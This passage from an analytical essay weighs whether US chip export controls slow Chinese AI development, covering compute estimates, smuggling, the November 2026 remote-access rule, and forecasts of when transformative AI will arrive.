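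R1 also came at a favorable time. Companies had only just begun to train models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes. Amodei wrote that at that stage, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 produced huge gains, so several companies could keep up for a while. He expected this to end as spending on the method rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* replied that Amodei had neglected R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The organization behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero more important than R1.

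Neither side's larger prediction has come true so far. Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters, which should have widened the gap between models. But using Epoch AI's index, Interconnects puts the lag of open models at roughly three to seven months since R1. DeepSeek became more efficient but did not catch up. Its score rose from 142 in May 2025 to 146 that December with hardly any more training compute, while the American frontier rose from 147 to 153.

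Later Chinese models are more useful than R1 was. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. In AISI's July 2026 tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released several months earlier. But according to American officials and press reports cited by Anthropic, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. If so, the result doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done without them.

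### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Some critics go further and argue that the controls made Chinese developers better. A company that cannot buy more chips has to find ways to use fewer, and it can risk trying unusual designs. A failed design costs much more at a company with a vast training budget, so that company may prefer methods it knows will work. DeepSeek did invent a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power.

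In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) credits another advantage, openness, with keeping Chinese developers near the frontier despite their shortage of compute. Most of these developers publish their models and charge little for using them. Wide adoption then leads to improvements, which bring further adoption. By March 2026, programmers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

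The reply is that finding efficiencies takes compute. A researcher with an idea for a training method that uses less compute must test it, often on large models, and a company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many tests. Some improvements also save more at large scale than at small scale, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer came from Google, and the first reasoning model came from OpenAI. Anthropic therefore describes better algorithms as "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it."

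The Chinese companies are also at a disadvantage on pay. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Even if scarcity inspires better methods, they close the gap only if American companies cannot use them. A published method that triples efficiency does so for both sides, so a tenfold deficit in compute remains tenfold. Chinese developers' openness helps them learn from one another, but it also lets American companies use their discoveries. The controls may well have made DeepSeek more inventive, but there is little evidence that this has reduced the American lead.

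### The same model, fewer copies

Benchmarks compare one copy of a model with one copy of another, so they don't measure the most direct effect of a shortage. Suppose the leader has a million chips and its rival has 100,000 of the same kind. The leader uses a tenth of its chips for three months to train a model with 100 billion parameters. The rival can train an identical model in the same time, but only by using all its chips.

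To run this model, a chip must perform about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. At 400 trillion operations a second, it can produce 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 100 copies of the model to write 20 tokens a second each. The leader can therefore run 100 million copies at once and the rival 10 million. The real numbers would be lower, because memory speed also limits how fast a chip can produce tokens, but the ratio would still be ten to one. The rival would not change that ratio by stealing the leader's model or downloading an open one.

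The rival could run more copies by using a smaller model, but that model would be less capable. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 71.5% on a difficult science test. A distilled version with 7 billion parameters would allow about five times as many copies, but it scored 49.1% on the same test.

Ten million copies is still a large number, and a government may divert chips from businesses and consumers to its police or army. But chips for running AI are scarce everywhere. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a government that diverts chips gives up valuable civilian uses.

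More copies can also make the next model better. If AI systems can do useful AI research, a company that runs ten times as many of them will improve its methods faster, and the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in compute stays the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within the next few years.

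## Whether the controls reduce the compute China can use

These effects depend on how short of compute China is. Chinese companies get compute from four sources: chips made in China, chips imported under a US license, smuggled chips, and remote access to chips in data centers abroad. The controls have almost certainly reduced the total, but estimates of what remains differ severalfold, and there is especially little evidence on smuggling and remote access.

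### Why the published ratios disagree

Some analysts compare all the compute each country has, while others compare the chips each makes in a year. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute, nearly five times China's 15%. RAND, a research organization, thought the United States could have up to ten times as much compute as China in high-performance clusters. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that Chinese-owned compute in 2026 will be less than 5% of the American total, a gap of more than twentyfold. This projection excludes rented chips.

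The gap in yearly production is much larger. Feith, the Hudson Institute fellow, cited estimates for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. It expected American production to equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, a Blackwell model, and Huawei's production to equal between 62,000 and 160,000. That is a ratio of between 43:1 and 111:1.

China's position looks better when measured by total compute because it still uses chips it imported in earlier years. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024 alone, though most were weakened models such as the H800 and H20.

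Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method but warns that it ignores memory and software, which also determine how useful a chip is. Tao gives China's official total compute in June 2025 as 788 billion billion operations a second, which equals nearly 800,000 H100s.

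Anthropic's *2028* paper gives another figure, an American advantage of roughly elevenfold, which it credits to "one study" without giving a method or error range. The figure assumes that Washington tightens its rules, so it is a forecast and not a measure of the present gap.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. US rules stop it from having them made at TSMC, so it relies on Chinese factories, chiefly SMIC's. SMIC cannot buy EUV lithography machines, so it uses older ones and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which adds steps and produces more defective chips.

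This method can still support growing output. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, notes that TSMC and Samsung once used it at scale. It also cites a press report that SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its line for Huawei from 20% to 40% in a year. At that time, Japan and the Netherlands still allowed their toolmakers to service machines already in Chinese factories.

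Anthropic's paper also states that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These numbers match those in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis written after President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the number of chips he expected each company to make by the performance listed in its published plans.

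The 4% and 2% come from McGuire's high case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In one passage he gives the 2026 share as about 5%. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic therefore quoted the figures less favorable to its own argument, but it presented them as a forecast, whereas McGuire had offered them as a very generous assumption.

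The number of chips Huawei made in 2025 is uncertain. The Commerce Department said 200,000, people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, and McGuire's high case assumed 800,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do each chip's processing, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Some of those dies came from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which had illicitly made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. McGuire suspects that most of Huawei's best chips may contain TSMC dies.

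McGuire's comparison covers only one company on each side, so it omits both China's other chip designers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also uses chips' specifications rather than their measured performance, which favors Huawei. The specifications of Huawei's Ascend 910C come close to the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs only 60% as well. Correcting for these problems might move the 2026 figure by a few percentage points, but Huawei would still be far behind.

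Chinese developers seem to prefer Nvidia chips to domestic ones for training. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that most still train on Nvidia chips while using more Chinese ones for inference. DeepSeek, however, plans to train its next major model, due in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950.

### Licensed imports

The H200 policy of January 2026 could have changed how much computing power China can use. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

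Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached mainland China. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. As of August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

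Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. The figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. If the chips sold for $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not say why or for how long.

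Goel reports that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200 chips each, or a million in all. Beijing blocked most of these chips. Each purchase needs approval from China's economic planning agency, and Beijing wants companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers do not lose customers. Companies are allowed to use them in Hong Kong, but power and data center space there are limited.

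McGuire had thought that China refused the weaker H20 as a negotiating ploy to get better chips. But China continued to limit the H200 after Washington had approved it, which suggests that protecting Chinese chipmakers was at least as important.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers probably brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Later estimates have to rely on criminal cases and news reports, which cover only detected smuggling.

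In the largest prosecution, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic. If the allegations are true, the servers held about 60,000 chips, assuming $40,000 of server value per chip.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The US government has confirmed that it is investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials that June. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the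 criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

The two departments' statement of November 17, 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed. The more serious claims come from journalists and other investigators. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes an October 2025 investigation that accused Megaspeed of helping to move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. It also cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the no-sell listing. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship.

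Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, accused the department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. The government replies that it is enforcing the rules. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

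Supporters of the controls argue that smuggling does not defeat them. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes smuggled chips as arriving in small, irregular batches, often at high prices and without warranties. A developer cannot easily build a large training cluster from them. The Supermicro charges, if true, cast doubt on whether the batches are small. Together with the Megaspeed allegation and a separate $300 million case in California, they involve almost $5 billion. That is about half of the $10 billion that Amodei doubted anyone could hide, and investigators eventually noticed it.

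Keeping China's total supply of chips low also does not stop a particular buyer from getting them. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Chinese universities on the US blacklist obtained Nvidia chips. A police agency or weapons laboratory that needs a few hundred could presumably do the same.

### Remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could rent one abroad. It sent its data and programs over the internet to a data center in Malaysia, for example, and received the trained model or its output in return. Export law covered shipments of chips, and the rented chips stayed abroad. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned suppliers about training models for Chinese companies, but only where the work might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according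 to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia. It thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips in the United States, but prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

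ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending signals between China and the data center. A reader replied on its site that this delay should not prevent training, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. The reader is more likely to be right, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, and Alibaba and ByteDance have apparently managed large training runs this way.

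The amount of compute China rents is the least certain of the four quantities. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes these figures from Nikkei Asia and gives no method or error range. The May 2026 post on cloud renting treats the amount as unknown.

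Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The US government has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so if he is right, the companies must have either used smuggled chips or rented access to Blackwells.

### Adding up the four sources

McGuire equates three million H200s with about 9% of the computing power that Nvidia will produce in 2026, so 100,000 H200s are about 0.3%. The table uses this rate to give a rough estimate of the total computing power China gained during the year.

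| Source | Assumption for 2026 | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | Huawei makes a million chips, as in McGuire's median case | Just under 3% |
| Licensed imports | 100,000 H200s enter the mainland | 0.3% |
| Smuggled chips | 60,000 chips as powerful as the H200, about the size of the alleged Supermicro diversion | 0.2% |
| Remote access | A quarter of the total, as the Institute for Progress estimates | 1.2% |
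| Total | | About 4.7% |

China's total is then about 5% of Nvidia's output, though it could easily be half or twice that. Huawei's production alone could be from 1% to 5%, the smuggling figure is little more than a guess, and the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add almost 2% if companies used them. The remote access figure is also uncertain because the Institute for Progress estimated it as a share of all China's compute, not of the compute added in one year.

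The ratio of total compute is lower than this because it includes older chips, but it should rise. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. If the United States adds another 100 in a year and China adds 4.7, the ratio goes from 10:1 to almost 14:1.

Ending remote access would have a similar effect. If China has one unit of compute for every ten American units and rents a quarter of it, losing the rented part would raise the ratio from 10:1 to about 13:1 (10 ÷ 0.75). If American or allied companies then used the chips that Chinese customers had rented, the ratio would be nearly 14:1. If China rented a third of its compute, as the Institute for Progress expects by the end of 2027, losing that third would alone raise the ratio from 10:1 to 15:1.

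If China's compute deficit grew from 10:1 to 13:1, Chinese models would fall only two or three months further behind, according to the formula for turning a deficit into a delay. The effect on training could be larger, because Chinese companies appear to rent the best chips and use them for their most advanced models. China would also be able to run a quarter fewer copies of its models, unless it bought or made chips to replace the rented ones.

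### The rule of November 2026

Whether China loses that quarter depends on the remote access rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security released on November 16, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know it provides or will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from China or another restricted country. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

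According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule counts "linked data centers" together and includes indirect access, so a data center cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among connected sites or selling through a middleman. The rule can also apply to chips a center already has, if the center later starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit.

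Whether a company counts as Chinese depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the test more broadly, to include companies owned or controlled by people in a restricted country. Either way, suppliers must ask data centers about their customers' direct and indirect owners. If a data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. On Legal 500's stricter reading, the rule then presumes that the supplier knows a license is necessary.

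In Malaysia, Brazil and the other three newly added countries, American buyers are exempt from the license requirement only if they meet reporting requirements. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get licenses, or they face future export restrictions.

Chinese companies can still rent unlimited computing power for "commercial recommender systems," as long as the data center reports the use to the Bureau. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes these as systems that suggest products or content to users based on their past purchases, searches and demographics. This exception could matter to a company like ByteDance, whose business relies on these systems. It could also be hard to police, since the same chips can train a language model.

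The limit restricts training more than inference. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 750 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's R1 in about five months, but would take about seven years to train one that used as much compute as GPT-5. The same chips could run about 75,000 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, each generating text at a normal pace. A Chinese company could multiply that number by renting from several data centers, if officials did not consider them linked. The rule's stated purpose is to hinder the training of advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but many forms of misuse depend on inference.

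The rule also governs exports and overseas data centers, so it appears to leave open the American route that the Carnegie Endowment described. Officials will judge applications from data centers case by case, with no presumption of denial. As of early December 2026, the Bureau had not explained how it would weigh them, exactly how the recommender exception would work, or what would happen to a center that applied in time but had no answer after 90 days. The Bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

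The legal authority for the rule is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it clearer power over remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May. However, the Carnegie Endowment argued before the rule came out that the Bureau could already restrict renting by attaching conditions to its chip export licenses.

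Enforcement will partly depend on other governments. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Commerce Department may also penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. An early test could be a Malaysian data center full of Nvidia's most advanced servers, which is due to open in 2027 and supply a large Chinese technology company. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* attributes these details to a *New York Times* report.

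### What China would have bought

The effect of the controls is the difference between the compute China has and what it would have had without them. According to McGuire, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion. The same share of that would be $22 billion to $27 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter were $2.4 billion.

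If China received 20–25% of Nvidia's computing power, everyone else would receive three to four times as much as China. At the 4.7% estimated above, everyone else receives about twenty times as much. By this comparison, the controls have cut the computing power China adds each year to roughly a fifth to a quarter of what it would have been.

Chinese companies might not have matched American chip purchases even without the controls, though. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones. McGuire thinks this is mainly because Chinese companies can't get the chips, but Anthropic notes that Chinese developers also lack the revenue and capital of their American rivals. If a lack of money would have limited them to a seventh of American purchases anyway, the controls have cut China's yearly gain in compute by a little over 60%.

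At Amodei's fourfold rate of progress, raising the compute ratio from 7:1 to 20:1 adds about nine months to China's delay, and raising it from 3:1 to 20:1 adds about sixteen. These delays would follow if the ratio for new chips also held for each country's total compute, which would take years. The effect so far is smaller, and distillation reduces it further.

The controls on chipmaking machines have probably widened the gap as well. Without them, SMIC could have bought better equipment, and without the limits on foreign manufacturing, Huawei could have kept ordering chips from TSMC. But without the controls, Chinese companies would also have had less reason to buy Huawei's chips. Even in 2024, when the only Nvidia chips they could legally buy were weakened versions, they received about five of those for every chip Huawei made.

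China's own import limits account for part of today's shortage. The United States had cleared Chinese companies to buy up to a million H200s, with about as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output in McGuire's median case, but Beijing let in perhaps a tenth of them. China began subsidizing its chip industry in 2014, years before the controls, so it might eventually have limited imports anyway. But the controls have given it a stronger reason to do so, because a country that depends on American chips can lose them whenever American policy changes.

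## When transformative AI might arrive, and why the date matters

The third premise is that transformative AI will arrive while China is short of compute. The shortage began once the controls took effect, and it will end when China reaches self-sufficiency, the point at which its factories can make enough competitive AI chips without foreign chips or tools. China will already have the chips it needs if transformative AI arrives too early, and will be making its own if it arrives too late. In the second case, the controls will have cost American companies their Chinese sales without holding China back.

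### How soon a control takes effect

A ban on chip sales takes one to two and a half years to weaken a rival's new models. A developer needs about six to twelve months to buy and install chips, then six to eighteen months to develop and train a model on them. The effect on inference comes sooner, because a company can run its existing models on new chips as soon as it installs them. If the United States banned a type of chip in January 2027, China could run fewer copies of its models than it otherwise would from the second half of that year, and its new models would start to be weaker in 2028 or 2029.

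A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect, since factories can keep using the machines they have. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and the effect on SMIC was clear by about 2023. That suggests a delay of around four years before chip production suffers, and another one or two years before AI models do. The delay for limits on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably falls somewhere between the two.

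These delays apply only to new restrictions. The original controls date from 2022 and already limit what China can buy, so their effect now depends on whether transformative AI arrives before China becomes self-sufficient in chips. The remote access rule of November 2026 should also work unusually fast, because it can cut off access to chips that Chinese companies are already using.

### When China might make enough chips of its own

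Amodei expected Chinese chipmakers to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, which would take them to the second half of the 2030s. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, was more pessimistic about China's prospects. He put Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment more than 15 years behind the best American ones. He said China would have to copy nearly a dozen types of machine, each comparable in complexity to the James Webb Space Telescope.

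China's progress in lithography has been slow. By 2025, 23 years after it was founded, the country's best-known lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had not produced an immersion machine, the older type that SMIC buys from ASML. EUV machines are far harder to build, so China will probably lack its own until at least 2030 and perhaps until well into the 2030s. Chipmakers can partly compensate by printing patterns in several passes on older machines, but this method probably reaches its limit at about the generation of chips that TSMC began mass-producing in 2025.

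China spends heavily on chipmaking. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, expected it to buy $38 billion of equipment in 2025, more than half the combined total for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Self-sufficiency will also come gradually. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reports that Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips. A country can train one good model on its own chips long before it can make enough of them to match American companies.

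Critics argue that the controls bring China closer to self-sufficiency. ICLE quotes chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that China will win in the long term because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term." Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, adds in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that suppliers may reorganize to avoid American technology, which would reduce what future controls could restrict.

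Allen replies that the drive for self-sufficiency came first. China announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 set the goal of replacing imported chips in key industries. He concedes that China "doubled down" after earlier American sanctions on the technology companies ZTE and Huawei.

But China's buyers had not followed the government's plan. Researchers at CSET examined 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. If even the military preferred American chips, private companies had little reason to buy Chinese ones. The controls gave them a reason, and Huawei gained customers that subsidies alone had not won.

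The controls have also made it harder for Huawei to serve those customers. According to ICLE, SMIC had planned to process hundreds of thousands of silicon wafers a month on its advanced lines, but the restrictions on chipmaking machines held it to the low tens of thousands. Extra demand does little to raise Huawei's output while it is short of SMIC's chips and high-bandwidth memory, so the controls have so far probably slowed Chinese chipmaking more than they have sped it up. That could change over a decade, because money from guaranteed customers can pay for research that ends the shortages.

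Beijing refused most of the H200s on offer, which fits Allen's account better than the critics'. This suggests that selling China more American chips does not reliably weaken its drive for self-sufficiency, though a government that had never lost access to those chips might have been less strict.

### The forecasters who moved their date twice

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. The group then postponed its dates. Its new model from December 2025 allowed for shortages of electricity, data centers and chips, and gave central dates of May 2031 for AI that can do nearly all software development by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (一色, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 2026). In February 2026 the group judged that progress had run at about two-thirds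 of the pace in its scenario (Observer, *Revisiting the AGI Timeline*, 2026).

By April the forecasts were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. He relied mainly on the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought this horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

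This method's weakness is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore came to prefer a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and projected its growth forward. Their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It measured improvement with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the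 speedup to AI's help with research, which human researchers still direct.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast back to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" that year unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean a set of AI systems that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November at less than 4%.

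Their methods produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of the methods depend on data from one company, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published study most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

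Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it had a financial interest in appearing to be ahead. METR's judgment deserves more weight than Anthropic's because METR takes no payment from AI companies, but outsiders cannot check that judgment.

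If METR is right, the case for the controls is stronger in one respect, because a company's ability to run more copies of its models already matters for its research.

### Other forecasts and what they measure

Other forecasters give later dates, most of them for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. In early 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By late July, its median forecast had moved to October 2032. Metaculus's definition requires a system that can also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. The median for "weakly general" AI, which doesn't have to control a robot, was August 2028.

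The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters in April and May 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's definition of AGI required it to outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that it will arrive before 2100.

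AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked 2,778 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. It also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and that answer gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates should have been close, since an occupation is a collection of tasks, but the change in wording moved the answer by 69 years.

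Companies give the earliest dates and often the vaguest definitions. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechBullion reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, expected human-level performance on most professional tasks by some time in 2027, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave even odds of AGI by 2030. Nathan Benaich, an investor, ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", but Lee points out that nobody can score this prediction because it doesn't define AGI. Of Benaich's ten predictions the year before, two came true, five partly did and three failed.

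| Forecast | What has to arrive | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Trends and a model of AI research | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | The same | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Company target | March 2028 |
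| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI | Users' predictions | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI, including robotics | Users' predictions | Median October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Survey of researchers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at 90% of non-physical work | Expert panel | Median 2050 |
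| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | Survey of researchers | 50% chance by 2116 |

Differences in definition account for some of this spread. An automated researcher can exist inside one company years before robots can do a plumber's job, and Metaculus's two medians are four years apart for a similar reason. But the AI Futures Project's definition of white-collar AI is close to the Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition of AGI, and their forecasts are still more than twenty years apart. The panel answered before METR's findings, which may account for a little of the gap. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

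Recent results favor the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of the institute's panel, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed it. Experts and skilled forecasters underestimated progress on most measures, while company leaders expected it only slightly too soon, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18.

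Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Their errors were mostly about what AI can do, so the record supports early dates for an automated researcher more than for transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, which requires the economy to change.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States tightens its controls, the change takes effect in 2028, and China would reach self-sufficiency in 2035. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2028, a 45% chance of arriving from 2028 to 2034, and a 35% chance of arriving later or never. The tightening then matters in 45% of cases.

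Now suppose the tightening leads China to invest more and reach self-sufficiency in 2032. If 15 of the 45 percentage points fall in 2032–2034, the tightening matters in only 30% of cases. The table repeats the calculation for someone who expects transformative AI about as early as the AI Futures Project does, and for someone whose forecast is closer to that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. All the percentages are illustrative.

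| View of arrival | Before 2028 | 2028–2031 | 2032–2034 | 2035 or later, or never | Tightening matters if self-sufficiency comes in 2035 | If it comes in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 20% | 30% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 30% |
| Early | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Late | 5% | 8% | 7% | 80% | 15% | 8% |

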